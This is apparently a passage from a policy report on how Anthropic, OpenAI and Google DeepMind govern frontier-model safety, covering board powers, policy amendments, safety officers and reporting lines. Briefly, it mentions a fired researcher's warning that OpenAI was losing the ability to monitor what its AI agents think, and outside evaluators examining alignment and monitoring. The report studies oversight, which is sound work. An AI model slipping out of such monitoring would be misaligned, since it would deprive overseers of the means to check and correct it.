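Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the SSC can review leadership's decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The framework does not limit this power to particular kinds of decision, so the board could reverse the chief executive's acceptance of a model's remaining risk as well as the decision to launch the model.

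The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a PBC called OpenAI Group. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities in their states and could have challenged the plan in court, but both negotiated conditions instead. Delaware's attorney general set out her conditions in a statement of no objection, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with the company on similar terms.

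Under the Delaware terms, the SSC remains a committee of the Foundation, not of the company. It can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings as an observer and receive its information on safety and security. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, must balance stockholders' interests against the company's public purpose even when discussing a dangerous model.

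On the ladder of decision rights, the SSC holds a veto. Releases do not need its approval, so the committee must find out about a problem before it can act. The chair's access to board meetings helps, but a dispute between the SAG and the chief executive might never come up at one. Another weakness is that the two boards overlap. The terms gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who did not also sit on the company's board. Most of the people supervising the company could therefore also sit on its board.

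A safety lead at OpenAI who gets the attention of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has a stronger ally in a dispute over one model than the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) would be in an ordinary case at Anthropic. This is because the SSC can halt the release itself, whereas the LTBT would have to work through directors or wait for a review. OpenAI also cannot remove the attorneys general's conditions by publishing a new version of its framework, and it must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant governance changes.

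### Alphabet's board and the White House accord

Google DeepMind has no foundation or trust above it. Alphabet's directors can overrule managers, as any board can, but the 2025 Frontier Safety Framework gave them no role in approving models. The most senior body the framework named was Google's Trust and Compliance Council, which is not a board committee.

A committee of Alphabet's board may still have some responsibility for AI through its general duties. Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance in 2025, when it settled a shareholder lawsuit about antitrust compliance, and that committee's oversight could include dangerous models. But general oversight of risk is much weaker than the SSC's power to halt a release, and a DeepMind researcher would have to get a concern past managers at both DeepMind and Google before the directors considered it.

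The White House has asked companies to involve their boards more. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic and OpenAI already had board committees with safety in their names, so the committee provision may require the most change at Google. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It doesn't give safety staff a right that they could use against an unwilling executive.

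### Who may amend the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them. The board must consult the LTBT but does not need its consent. The RSO is the only member of the safety staff guaranteed a part in this process. If the chief executive and the RSO must both agree to a proposal, which is the natural reading, the RSO can also refuse to propose a change that would weaken the RSO's own role.

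This makes some of the trust's powers easier to remove than others. The company cannot remove the trust's right to elect directors by editing a safety policy, because that right is attached to the trust's share. But the trust's rights to request reviews and approve reviewers exist only because version 3.2 added them. After hearing the trustees' objections, the board could approve a version without those rights, and the trustees' main defence would be their influence over who sits on the board.

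OpenAI has two documents with different rules. One of them, the Preparedness Framework, contains the SAG's rights. Proposed changes to it go through the same process as a release, in which the SAG makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a designee decides. The person the SAG advises can therefore change its role, unless the board steps in.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, gives more people the right to start a change. They include the SAG, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary. OpenAI then presents material changes to the SSC, and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, "for oversight". The clause is headed "Update and approval process"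 but does not identify who approves an update. Oversight is also weaker than approval, because the SSC could presumably object to a change but the clause does not require OpenAI to wait for its answer.

| Document | Who may propose a change | Who approves it | Role of the board or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP 3.4 | The chief executive and the RSO | The board | The LTBT is consulted |
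| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | No list of proposers; the SAG reviews proposals | The chief executive or a designee | The board may reverse the decision |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The SAG, two heads of safety teams, three other named officers and executive leadership | No approver named | The SSC and the Irish subsidiary's board receive material changes for oversight |

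It is less clear who must approve a revision at Google DeepMind. The approval rights in its 2025 framework covered response plans and safety cases, which are judgements about particular models, not changes to the rules.

The law limits amendments mainly by making companies explain them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to the framework they maintain under the law, and OpenAI has adopted that timetable for its Frontier Governance Framework. But the documents that give safety staff their rights are largely separate from these frameworks. Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and handles legal requirements in other documents, so the legal duty to justify changes may not cover the clauses on the RSO. Anthropic does promise in the RSP to publish each new version by the date it takes effect and to record what changed. The August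 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes since the previous report.

### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, dropped the general commitment to pause and kept only narrower promises to delay, which depend on what competitors are doing.

Anthropic explained the change by reviewing what it had hoped the policy would achieve. The early versions promised that if a model reached a certain level of ability, the company would introduce matching safeguards. Anthropic expected this to push its own teams to build protections and to encourage competitors to adopt similar rules. It also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide the evidence to persuade governments to act, so that they might be helping to put the most demanding safeguards in place by the time those became necessary.

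Anthropic believes the first two hopes were largely met. The policy led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness.

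Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the later standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected that option because it would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

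Critics accept some of this reasoning but think the change damaged trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi gave Anthropic credit for announcing in advance that it would not keep its earlier commitments, but argued that people had relied on them and that breaking them made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another in future. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, maintained that the specific commitments had been a mistake and favoured aspirational goals. In a later post, thezvi called the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can alter it at any time. He thought the elements most likely to matter were the regular Risk Reports, the published safety roadmap and the points at which executives, the board and the trust can refuse.

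The disagreement is mainly about whether a promise is meant to produce the safest result in each situation or to bind the company when keeping it becomes difficult. On the first view, a company should revise its promise when circumstances change, and Anthropic's argument about less careful competitors is a reasonable ground for doing so. On the second, competition is the pressure the promise was meant to withstand. Safety staff need the second kind of promise, because they rarely need to cite a rule when executives already want to wait. The timing strengthens the critics' case, because Anthropic said openly that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels, where the old commitment would have been hardest to keep.

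Anthropic confirmed in April that the rewrite left it free to pause. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A voluntary pause may protect the public as well as a mandatory one while it lasts, but the people who chose it can also end it.

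### Smaller amendments and their readers

Version 3.2 strengthened the trust, but version 3.1 had loosened the internal review of Risk Reports. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in each report, which guaranteed safety staff that somebody other than the drafters would be assigned to criticise it. The current text requires Anthropic only to solicit comprehensive internal feedback, which need not come from separate reviewers. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications.

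Version 3.3, issued in May, changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to refer to damage far beyond that of COVID-19 and now covers damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which makes it broader in that respect. But a model now has to be able to replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit, whereas before it only had to help such teams significantly. It is hard to tell whether more or fewer models would cross the new threshold.

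The July version, 3.4, settled a dispute about automated AI research. AI tools might make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, while the overall pace stays steady or slows because other sources of progress are running out. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the trend might continue without accelerating. The argument is plausible, but it also means that the compulsory outside review would not apply in that case, so amending a definition can remove a check without changing the clause that creates it.

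Version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who must be allowed to see a complete Risk Report. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised the unredacted text to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises that text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to everyone else with regular clearance. The company explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely, especially as its workforce grows. This is a sensible precaution, since a leak could be dangerous if it revealed how to steal a model.

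But Anthropic also relies on these readers as a check, because according to the policy, employees who see the full report can object if they think the public version hides too much. Someone who reads only the redacted version may not know what to object to, and a fixed minimum of 200 will cover a smaller share of the staff as the company grows. The policy does not specify who the 200 must be, so some safety staff whose work the report describes may not get a copy.

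## Named officers who answer for safety

Many of the rights in these rules belong to a post, such as the RSO or the chair of the SAG, so their value depends partly on who holds the post and whether that person has to answer for the result. An officer is accountable for safety if outsiders can find out who she is, what her written duties are, what means she has for carrying them out, and what happens to her if she fails.

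Suppose a bank makes a risk officer responsible for keeping bad loans below a limit. If the bank doesn't publicly name her, regulators and customers can't question her. If nobody has written down her duties, she can say that any bad loan was someone else's job. If she has no analysts or access to the loan files, she can't do the work, and it would be unfair to blame her for the losses. And if she keeps her post and her bonus however many loans go bad, she faces no consequences for failing.

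The test of consequences needs care, because a company can also remove an officer for doing her job well. Ideally, the rules would let the company dismiss her easily for negligence but make it hard to do so because she refused a release.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer's six duties

Anthropic promised to appoint an RSO in the first version of its policy, and GovAI notes that it kept the promise in the versions that followed. Under version 3.4, Anthropic gives the RSO six duties:

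1. to propose updates to the policy as needed;
2. to approve relevant decisions on developing or deploying models, based on the company's risk assessments;
3. to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
4. to oversee how the company implements the policy, including the allocation of sufficient resources;
5. to receive and address reports of possible noncompliance;
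6. to make judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has a fuller job description than most corporate safety officers, but only the duties to approve and interpret give the RSO clear authority to decide anything. The duty to review contracts is weaker. If a large customer wanted a model with looser filters, the RSO would have to check the contract against the policy, but no clause requires Anthropic to wait for the result or drop the deal if the contract fails.

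The duty to oversee the allocation of resources is also weaker than it seems, because the policy doesn't promise the RSO any staff, money or computing power. Anthropic acknowledges that meeting its published safety goals takes collaboration, and in some cases sacrifices, from several parts of the company, and that this can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities. An RSO without a budget has to get colleagues to make those sacrifices, which will be much easier for a senior executive than for a newly hired compliance manager.

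If a report of noncompliance concerns the RSO's own conduct, the policy requires at least one of the people who receive it to be a board member. Anthropic commits to investigating the report and taking proportionate corrective action if it proves correct. But the policy doesn't specify a penalty or who may remove the RSO. The procedure also covers only breaches of the policy, so it would not apply to an RSO who followed every step but badly misjudged the risk and approved a model that turned out to be dangerous.

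### From Sam McCandlish to Jared Kaplan

The policy doesn't name the RSO. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was then chief technology officer, held the post during the policy's first year. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over with the October 2024 update, according to AI Productivity, a website that covers AI tools. Anthropic was hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling at the time, which suggests it expected someone other than Kaplan to do much of the daily work.

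Kaplan is probably still the RSO, although the evidence from 2026 is indirect. Writing about version 3.0 of the policy, thezvi listed the "CSO" with the chief executive, the board and the trust among those who could block a big advance in capabilities. The policy lists the RSO in that place, so he apparently meant Kaplan, who is chief science officer. Anthropic has issued four more versions since then, and the policy doesn't require it to announce a change of RSO. Anthropic therefore only partly passes the test of a named person, because the post is public but outsiders have to work out who holds it.

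McCandlish and Kaplan both had other large jobs. McCandlish ran technology, and Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes Kaplan as guiding the long-term research agenda and overseeing the development of foundation models with other senior technical leaders. Neither clearly counts as safety staff. This affects how much safety specialists can rely on the RSO's co-approval right, because the person they have to convince helps run the work that produced the model.

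### A co-founder who reviews his own work

The argument for giving the post to someone like Kaplan is that he can say no with less risk to himself. A chief executive can easily overrule or replace a mid-level manager, but a public break with a co-founder would alarm employees and investors. Even if Kaplan lost the RSO post, he would keep his say in how the co-founders cast their 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters.

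He also understands the models. In Aghion and Tirole's paper, a superior who knows too little to judge a proposal approves it. A research leader is much less likely to be in that position than a lawyer or an accountant. If he finds a problem, he can assign researchers to fix it, whereas a compliance officer might only be able to report it.

The argument against Kaplan serving as RSO is that he reviews his own work. The RSO approves relevant decisions on development as well as deployment, so Kaplan may have to approve plans he helped draw up. He also oversees whether safety work gets enough resources, while the research he leads competes for the same engineers and computing power. As a co-founder, he presumably also has a large financial interest in the company's success.

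Someone who has spent months on a model may, in good faith, take an ambiguous test result as reassuring when a stranger would find it worrying. Anthropic recognises this problem when it chooses outside reviewers for its Risk Reports. The people who conduct a review must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone there, which rules out relatives, partners and housemates. An employee could hardly meet that standard in full. Anthropic could still forbid the RSO to manage model development, but the policy does not.

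The chief executive's signature doesn't make up for this, because he is responsible for the company's revenue as well as its research. The board and the trust are further from the work, but they ordinarily learn of the decision only after the two executives have made it.

Which argument is stronger depends on the kind of dispute. If tests clearly show that a model is dangerous, the hard part is persuading a determined chief executive to wait, and a co-founder is well placed to do that. If the results are ambiguous, the reviewer's independence matters more, because the outcome depends on how the reviewer interprets the evidence. Anthropic's experience suggests that the second case is the more relevant one. Before the 2026 rewrite, the company had already conceded that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research required increasingly subjective assessments. Kaplan's double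 role is therefore a greater weakness now than in 2024. Adding the signature of a safety executive who has no part in building models would address much of that weakness while keeping the advantage of a co-founder who can refuse.

### OpenAI's safety posts and its two responsible companies

OpenAI has more senior posts with safety in the title, but its Frontier Governance Framework gives the people in them little individual responsibility. The framework mentions the head of preparedness and the head of safety systems only as people who may propose changes to it. It does not name them or give either one authority over a model.

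The recent history of OpenAI's preparedness post shows that a title can guarantee little. OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in 2023, led by MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the company moved him to work on AI reasoning in July 2024 without announcing the change. A former senior employee told the publication that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role with any power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post within a year and announced in April 2025 that he had become an intern on a healthcare team, which he presented as a return to hands-on work.

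A spokesperson then told Obsolete that OpenAI had consolidated all its governance of these risks under the SAG and divided the preparedness work among several teams. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group. The spokesperson described her as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including judgements about which safeguards were necessary. That made her the closest OpenAI had to an accountable safety officer, but the Preparedness Framework published the same day did not name the group's members. She had led the group for about two months, so a one-year term would have ended in early 2026 unless OpenAI's leadership reappointed her.

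OpenAI's list included a head of preparedness again by May 2026, when the company published the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI reorganised again that July, so the 2025 office-holders are a poor guide to the current ones. Amelia Glaese was vice president of research and safety in August 2026. Her statement that month about halted workloads suggests that she helped enforce the halt, or at least spoke for those who did. The framework does not include hers among the posts whose holders may propose changes. Her title also covers both research and safety, so she may face some of the same conflict as Kaplan.

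Unclear responsibilities also cause trouble inside a company. Another former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. Employees need to know those things before they can take a concern about a model to the right person.

The framework's section on responsibility assigns compliance with California's law to OpenAI OpCo LLC and compliance with the European code to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee the risks for European purposes. The section names no individual. For more detail on deployment decisions, OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which gives the final decision to the chief executive or a person he designates.

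These references lead to Sam Altman. He passes the four tests better than any of OpenAI's safety officers: he is well known, his right to decide is in writing, he commands the company's resources, and a board can reverse his decisions or replace him. But he also answers for OpenAI's growth. If he designates someone else to make a decision, the framework does not require OpenAI to publish that person's name, which makes it harder to tell who is accountable.

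### Google DeepMind's council leaders

Google DeepMind has named the leaders of its councils. According to Dragan and colleagues, in April 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility, co-chaired the RSC. This account is more than a year and a half old, so these positions may have changed.

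Like Kaplan, Legg is a founder with long experience of the subject and a senior scientific post at the company whose work he assesses. His authority differs from Kaplan's in that his council analyses risks and recommends measures. The RSC divides the roles more clearly between its two chairs, since King's job was responsibility and Ibrahim's was running the company, but the published description does not specify what happens if they disagree.

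Google DeepMind has known leaders who advise on safety, but nobody appears to be personally responsible for its Frontier Safety Framework or required by it to answer for a release. The framework's 2025 version did not specify which body would handle a given model. A council's chair may feel responsible for its decisions, but that is much weaker than a written duty to ensure that the company follows the framework. If the company released a model based on a poor safety case, each chair could blame the other council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

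The table gives the latest holder on record for each post and what the company's published rules or descriptions assign to it.

| Post | Latest holder on record | What the post involves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSO | Jared Kaplan, from October 2024 and probably still in 2026 | Six listed duties, including approval of relevant development and deployment decisions |
| OpenAI, chief executive | Sam Altman, 2026 | Final decision on launch and remaining risk, unless he designates someone else |
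| OpenAI, chair of the SAG | Sandhini Agarwal, April 2025 | Settles the group's recommendations when necessary |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, until early 2025; post listed without a name in May 2026 | May propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework |
| OpenAI, head of safety systems | Post listed without a name in May 2026 | May propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework |
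| OpenAI, vice president of research and safety | Amelia Glaese, August 2026 | No role listed in the Frontier Governance Framework |
| Google DeepMind, leader of the AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, April 2025 | Leads a group that recommends safety measures |
| Google DeepMind, co-chairs of the RSC | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, April 2025 | Lead reviews of research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles |

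### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers internal responsibility in more detail than the companies' own frameworks do. All three companies signed it in 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the EU AI Act's binding duties for models that pose systemic risk, which broadly means large-scale harm from the most capable models.

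Under the code's eighth commitment, a company agrees to define who is responsible for managing these risks at every level of the organisation, to give those people appropriate resources (including staff, money, access to information and computing power), and to promote a healthy attitude to risk. The commitment divides responsibility into four jobs: overseeing the company's handling of the risks, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that management, and providing assurance that it works.

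The code also describes an arrangement that the EU will presume to be good enough. A board committee or another independent body handles oversight. Executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles monitoring and must not also be responsible for research or product development. An internal auditor or someone in a similar position provides assurance.

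This arrangement addresses the problem of Kaplan's two roles. A head of research should be responsible for the risks of the research, since he is best able to reduce them, but somebody else should check how well he does it. If Anthropic wanted to rely on this part of the code, it could not use an executive with Kaplan's research duties as the monitor. It could keep him as RSO and have a colleague do the monitoring, because the RSO post comes from Anthropic's voluntary policy and the code doesn't mention it.

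The code therefore covers written duties and resources well, but it does less to make public who is responsible. The full framework that a company gives to the EU's AI Office must describe how the company allocates responsibility, but the company need not publish the names of the people involved. OpenAI calls its Frontier Governance Framework the public summary of that document, so European officials may know more than OpenAI's users about who does what there. The code also sets no personal penalty for an officer who fails, and fines under the AI Act fall on the company that provides the model.

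California's SB 53 requires less detail. Large developers, defined partly by annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a framework describing how they approach catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the internal governance that ensures the company carries out its own procedures. A company could satisfy this requirement by describing either committees or a single powerful officer, because the law does not require it to have a safety officer or name one. The law separately protects certain employees who report dangers.

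The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the company pays. That is tiny for a business like Anthropic, whose expected valuation was $1.5 trillion according to Reuters. Executives may worry more about the risk of a public lawsuit than about the fine.

These laws also don't automatically give the RSO's role legal force. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, while the RSO's written responsibility is for the RSP. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised that division. In a list of complaints reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he charges that the compliance framework is a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If Calvin is right, the framework that California can enforce requires less of Anthropic than the RSP does, and an RSO who wanted to stop a risky internal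 use of a model would have to rely on the RSP, which is voluntary.

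## Who safety teams report to

An officer who signs off on a release relies on tests that other people run, and those people's managers decide how many testers there are and what they work on next. Suppose twelve testers need six weeks to examine a new model, and the head of research, who manages them, moves four to another project. The remaining eight need nine weeks. If the launch date stays the same, the officer must either hold up the release for three weeks or approve it with a third of the tests undone. She can still refuse to approve it, but the head of research has made that harder without having to argue with her about the model.

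Managers can also dismiss safety staff. OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), one of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that he learned in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety that the company no longer trusted him. He believed he was fired for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the episode suggests that safety researchers can't rely on a safety executive to protect their jobs.

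### Three lines of defence

Banks and insurers often divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who take risks in their daily work, such as a bank's lending desk, and who must keep those risks within limits. The second line is a risk or compliance department, which sets the limits, monitors the first line and challenges its decisions. The third line is independent audit, which checks whether the other two do what they claim.

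Each line reports to someone different. The lending desk reports to the head of lending. The risk department usually reports to a chief risk officer outside the lending business, although both executives may report to the same chief executive. Auditors report to a board committee, so the chief executive can't easily suppress their findings. The European code's model arrangement similarly separates the executives who run research from the one who monitors its risks.

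In an AI company, the first line includes the researchers who train a model and the safety staff who teach it to refuse dangerous requests or who build filters around it. These safety staff count as first line because they make part of the product. The staff who test whether the model is dangerous and whether the filters work belong in the second line. Job titles seldom follow this division. The engineer who built a filter may be the person best able to break it, and a single "safety" department may do both jobs under one manager.

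### OpenAI puts safety under research

OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader in July 2026, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, which relays a report by Wired, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent one.

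Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, in the little-known newsletter aidatumpoint. The claim is plausible because Chen announced the change himself. If Chen reports to Sam Altman, as a chief research officer normally would, there are two managers between Jain and the chief executive. Jain's direct reports have three managers between them and the chief executive, two of whom are also responsible for research.

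Heidecke's job had already combined the first two lines. According to The Next Web, his responsibilities included both making models safer, through alignment and methods for rewarding good behaviour during training, and testing them for dangerous capabilities. The July change put all of this under an executive who is also responsible for research. By The Next Web's count, it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a research leader.

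The SAG gives safety staff another route to Altman, because its recommendations go to the chief executive or his designee, not to Chen. But its members are OpenAI leaders with their own jobs and managers. A member who works for Glaese might have to recommend against a release that Glaese and Chen both want. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group in April 2025, left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), which doesn't mention whether she was still chair.

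When managers change often, a tester may have to persuade each new one that her work deserves time and staff. Axios reports that Wired described the reorganisation of OpenAI's alignment teams as messy. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* reports that Robinson, who had helped develop the system cards that describe OpenAI's models, also left in October.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI described the change as part of a "streamlining process" before its share sale, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

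An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement were "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) both include the statement. Constantin added the denial after publishing her article, and the Financial Times had not withdrawn its own report by then.

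The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. In both, different people are in charge of different risks, and OpenAI's three areas match the three that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It is unclear whether these people still form a team. OpenAI's statement names no head of preparedness, although the company had hired one earlier in the year. He was Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic in February and stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that can improve itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian report. He may have become one of the three leaders in OpenAI's statement. If so, both accounts could be true, with OpenAI describing the people and work that remained and the Financial Times describing the end of the team under a single head.

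Constantin thought the important change was that no single team could now see all the risks together. Some dangers do cross the boundaries between teams. For example, a model that is only moderately good at biology might become much more dangerous if it can also break into a laboratory's network and copy unpublished research. By OpenAI's account, Jain is best placed to combine the three assessments, and the SAG can do so when it reviews a model. But Jain also runs the rest of the safety organisation, whereas combining the assessments would have been the main part of a head of preparedness's job.

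The 2026 arrangement may be temporary. OpenAI had also divided the preparedness work among several teams by April 2025, then hired a new head of preparedness less than a year later.

OpenAI did close other safety teams. It dissolved Superalignment, which it had promised a fifth of its computing power, in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders left. AGI Readiness followed in October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Its economic researchers moved under OpenAI's chief economist and the rest went to other teams, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company disbanded Mission Alignment early in 2026 and transferred its seven employees elsewhere. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left by August. In each case, management could close the team without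 amending a safety framework.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that could serve as a partial third line: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to some of the internal resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

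Apollo's terms give it some independence. It will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose any refusal to attest.

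These terms are weaker than a bank auditor's in one important way, because an auditor answers to a committee of the board, whereas the assessors have agreements with the company they are assessing. The published terms that thezvi quotes give the SSC no part in supervising the assessors. Goodfire's work is even less like an audit, since it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, whom Goodfire will help to debug training runs. Anthropic's management has less freedom to choose its outside evaluators, because the LTBT must approve the external reviewers of Risk Reports, though not everyone else who evaluates the company's models.

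### Anthropic's safety researchers and the RSO

At Anthropic, at least one safety team lead has reported to the RSO. When Jan Leike, who had co-led Superalignment, moved to Anthropic in May 2024 to lead an alignment team, TechCrunch wrote that he would report to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. If Kaplan reported to Dario Amodei, Leike was two levels below the chief executive. Kaplan became RSO, the company's main safety post, in October 2024.

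If that reporting line still holds, an alignment lead at Anthropic who thinks a model is unsafe can tell his own manager, Kaplan, who can refuse to approve the release. At OpenAI, Jain would have to persuade Glaese, Chen and then Altman, or go through the SAG. But the alignment lead is no more independent than Jain, because both depend on a research executive for staff and pay.

The report about Leike is two and a half years old, and Anthropic has grown a great deal since. It is also unclear who manages the leads of safeguards and of dangerous-capability evaluations, or how many levels of management separate them from Amodei. This could change the comparison considerably, because Anthropic has a real second line if the evaluation lead reports to an executive with no part in building models. If she reports to Kaplan, the same person may oversee a model's development, manage the people who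 test it, and sign the result.

### Google DeepMind and the rest of Google

Google DeepMind's safety teams have also combined first-line and second-line work. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described how the Frontier Safety Team had coordinated work on the framework across the company. The team's task was to advance the science of assessing severe risks and to refine the framework as it learned more. It had developed tests for dangerous capabilities, particularly in AI agents, and run them on the company's best models.

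In August 2024, members of Google DeepMind's safety teams said that frontier safety and AGI alignment formed one team within a larger safety and alignment organisation under Anca Dragan. That organisation also included the people who trained the then-current Gemini models to behave safely. Dragan was therefore in charge of building some protections as well as testing for dangers, much as Heidecke was at OpenAI.

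The team's members said Shane Legg was their executive sponsor. A sponsor speaks up for a team among senior executives but doesn't necessarily manage it or control its budget. It is unclear who managed Dragan, or how many levels of management separated her from Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The same is true of Helen King, the senior director of responsibility in 2025. King co-chaired the RSC with the chief operating officer but may not have reported to her.

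Hassabis answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. In April 2024, Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building models. He put other responsibility teams into Google's central Trust and Safety group, which is outside DeepMind. Staff in that group could question a Gemini release without depending on Hassabis for their pay. If the group reviews DeepMind's most dangerous models, this arrangement looks more like a bank's second line of defence than anything known about Anthropic or OpenAI, but the 2025 framework did not require such reviews. Disputes between the group and DeepMind would ultimately go to Pichai, who is also responsible for Google's profits.

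The table places the main groups in the three lines. Dates mark arrangements that may have changed.

| Line | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: build the model and its protections | Research teams, which Kaplan helps lead; safeguards staff, whose manager is unknown | Research and safety staff under Glaese | Gemini developers; safety trainers under Dragan (2024) |
| Second: test and challenge | Evaluation staff, whose manager is unknown; Kaplan as RSO, although he also leads research | Preparedness leads under Jain, who reports to Glaese; the SAG | Frontier safety staff under Dragan (2024); the RSC; Google's Trust and Safety group and Trust and Compliance Council |
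| Third: check independently | External reviewers of Risk Reports, with the LTBT's approval | Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, under agreements with the company | Unknown; Google has signed the White House accord, which covers an external auditor |

### Integration and separation

Chen defends OpenAI's arrangement as a way to give safety work "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. After the preparedness report, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly argued that the company's technical advances required "more robust" safeguards and closer ties between research, safety, security and model development, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

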